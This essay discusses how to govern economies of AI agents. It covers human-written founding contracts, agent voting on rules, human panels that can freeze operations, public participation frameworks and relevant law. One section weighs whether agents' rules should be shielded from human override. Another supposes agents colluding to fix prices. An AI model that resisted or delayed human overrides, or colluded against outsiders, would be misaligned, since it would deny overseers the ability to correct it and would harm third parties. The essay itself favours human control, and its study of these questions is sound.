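People write the founding contracts, which set the purpose and hard limits of the agents' economy. They also write the procedures for making further rules. Agents can't amend either, but they can pass contracts that divide up a job and set its budget, deadline and quality standard. A proposal needs five sponsors. The agents discuss it and then rank all the options, with at least 60% taking part. They adopt the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons. Software rejects any result that breaks the founding limits.

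Another check confirms that the installed contract matches the proposal the agents approved. This wouldn't have caught the faulty welfare law in Rehm's fishery, because the proposal already contained the mistake when the agents voted on it.

A panel of at least five people can freeze operations, impose sanctions and amend the founding contracts. Every agent has a registered owner, who pays a deposit and loses some of it if the agent misbehaves. Software can also freeze suspicious work without waiting for the panel. This arrangement makes it clear who can intervene and who is responsible. It does less to make the rules readable, because only people who can read code can understand a public contract.

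Ruan and Zhang's central claim is that if each owner has to answer for an agent, and most owners are reasonable, the whole group will behave as people want. This doesn't follow when owners profit from harming outsiders. If sellers' agents agree to fix prices, the sellers have no financial reason to stop them unless the panel intervenes. The proposal lets the economy's funders define its purpose but gives customers and neighbours no comparable role.

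When Ruan and Zhang published the proposal, no one had tested the full system, and they had run only small pilots with five agents. The main experiment was still in progress. It was planned as 40 runs with 200 agents each, with fixed decision rules in place of the human panel, so even a good result wouldn't show that real people could keep up with the cases.

The plan also includes a measure, the "endogenous compliance premium", that compares rules that contracts enforce with rules that appear only in prompts. It would therefore measure the effect of enforcement, and couldn't show whether agents obey rules more because they made the rules themselves.

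### Whether an override needs a justification

Ruan and Zhang are inconsistent about how far people may overrule the agents. One listed feature of their system is that nobody outside it can override the contracts agents pass, but they also let the human panel freeze operations. Whether agents' rules deserve protection from outside override depends on where their authority comes from.

If principals have only lent their agents authority, overriding a rule the agents made is like a national legislature striking down a town's by-law. The town could make the by-law only because the legislature had given it the power. The best argument for this view is that it keeps control with the people who gave the authority, and no one has to settle first whether agents have interests of their own. The principals could cancel a rule at once, without persuading the agents or holding another vote.

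They might still owe each other an explanation. Suppose the agents of a hundred boat owners agree on a catch limit, and some owners sell their spare boats because of it. One owner couldn't fairly cancel the limit for everyone. The power to override it would belong to the owners together, under whatever procedure they had agreed on.

The opposing case assumes future agents that can understand what justice requires and reliably act on it, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think possible. If such agents freely agreed to a rule that harmed nobody else, an overseer who cancelled it for convenience would wrong them, much as cancelling a human club's rule would wrong its members. The overseer would need a good reason, such as harm to outsiders or a breach of the core rules. The agents would be entitled to hear that reason and object, and the overseer should choose the mildest measure that would work.

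Even on this view, overrides would remain possible. Courts strike down the decisions of human assemblies without denying that their members have rights. An emergency stop might also be justified because people can't yet verify what an agent values.

The two views lead to different practices only if the agents' own consent matters. Today's systems don't meet Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's standard, so for now the case for delegated authority is stronger. An operator who is unsure can record a reason for every override, which takes little effort and also helps the other principals detect abuse. Letting agents delay an override would be far riskier, since people may need to override agents most when the agents' judgement is faulty.

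### Authority from the people affected

Delegation doesn't help outsiders such as the fishing village. Another option is to give people some power over the rules that affect them. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for this is stronger when a decision affects third parties, when they can't reasonably avoid the effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify consulting them. The village could meet all three conditions.

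Their Democracy Levels framework, published at a machine-learning conference in 2025, describes how much power an organisation has handed over. The table applies it to a catch limit for fishing agents.

| Level | Power of the democratic process | How the villagers might take part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The operator sets the limit alone |
| 1 | It informs the decision | They recommend a limit, and the operator decides what to do with it |
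| 2 | It specifies a decision that applies by default | They write the limit, which the operator can veto only by a set procedure |
| 3 | It makes a binding decision | The operator must apply their limit if it is feasible |
| 4 | Binding decisions start automatically | They vote again whenever stocks fall below a set level |
| 5 | It also controls how and when such decisions happen | Their own institutions decide when to vote and by what method |

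A higher level isn't always better, because a binding process commits the operator to a poor decision if the participants are unrepresentative or poorly informed. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately from its level. For example, Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 because it makes binding decisions about individual posts, but its designers didn't intend it to represent the public.

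In 2023, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI model. Anthropic merged and reworded these to train a research model, and later used one of the clauses to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues place the project at level 1 because Anthropic decided what to do with the results. The project could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set its criteria for accepting the results beforehand, and would have reached level 3 if it had promised to adopt the results.

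If a search finds the rules for a group of agents, the public could choose the weights in the score. If the agents vote on their own rules, the public could write the core rules that the agents can't amend. Both tasks suit a public process better than reviewing every rule, because they come up less often and mostly concern values.

The same question arises over the documents that shape companies' models. In *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, Frazier (2026) objects that a few unrepresentative employees write them behind closed doors. His working group also asks, without answering, what would give any other process the right to bind a private company. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Frazier suggests a People's AI Constitution Council, but its details remain to be worked out.

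McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argue that a company's statement of its model's values is largely protected speech in the United States, so a law dictating those values would probably be unconstitutional. They think the government could still require companies to publish these statements, refuse to buy models that don't meet its specifications, or regulate what the models do. By their reasoning, a rulebook that tells agents how many fish to catch should be easier to regulate, because it is more like an instruction manual than a statement of belief.

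Publishing a model's rules helps even if the public has no vote on them because, as Carlsmith points out, people can then tell whether the model's behaviour is intended or a fault. Developers can also consult the models. Claude's constitution states that Anthropic has sought feedback from Claude models, and acknowledges that training on the document influences whether Claude endorses it. Because of that influence, Claude's objections are more informative than its approval.

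In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider describes a smaller-scale alternative in which each online community would write a plain-language constitution for a bot that runs its affairs. A supermajority of members could override the bot, and the platform could impose its own constitution above the community's. Schneider had long preferred ordinary software because it follows its rules predictably. He changed his mind reluctantly, partly because communities struggle to build and maintain such software.

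A plain-language constitution is easy to read, but its effects are harder to predict because the bot has to interpret it and may do so inconsistently. The bot's interpretation matters most when members want to overrule the bot, so ordinary software should count the override votes and carry out the result.

### What the law requires

Existing law mostly holds people and companies responsible for what AI systems do. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. An operator therefore couldn't escape a claim merely because its agents had voted for the harmful rule. It could still argue that it hadn't caused the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, so a record of what it tested would matter. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on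 the market from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was at fault.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with human control. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 14 requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

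Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance on AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what agents can access and to decide which actions need a person's approval. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. A reviewer who has already approved hundreds of harmless amendments is particularly at risk of this.

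These duties don't depend on whether agents voted for a rule or a search found it. An operator of a high-risk system would struggle to reconcile Article 14 with agent-made contracts that nobody outside can override.
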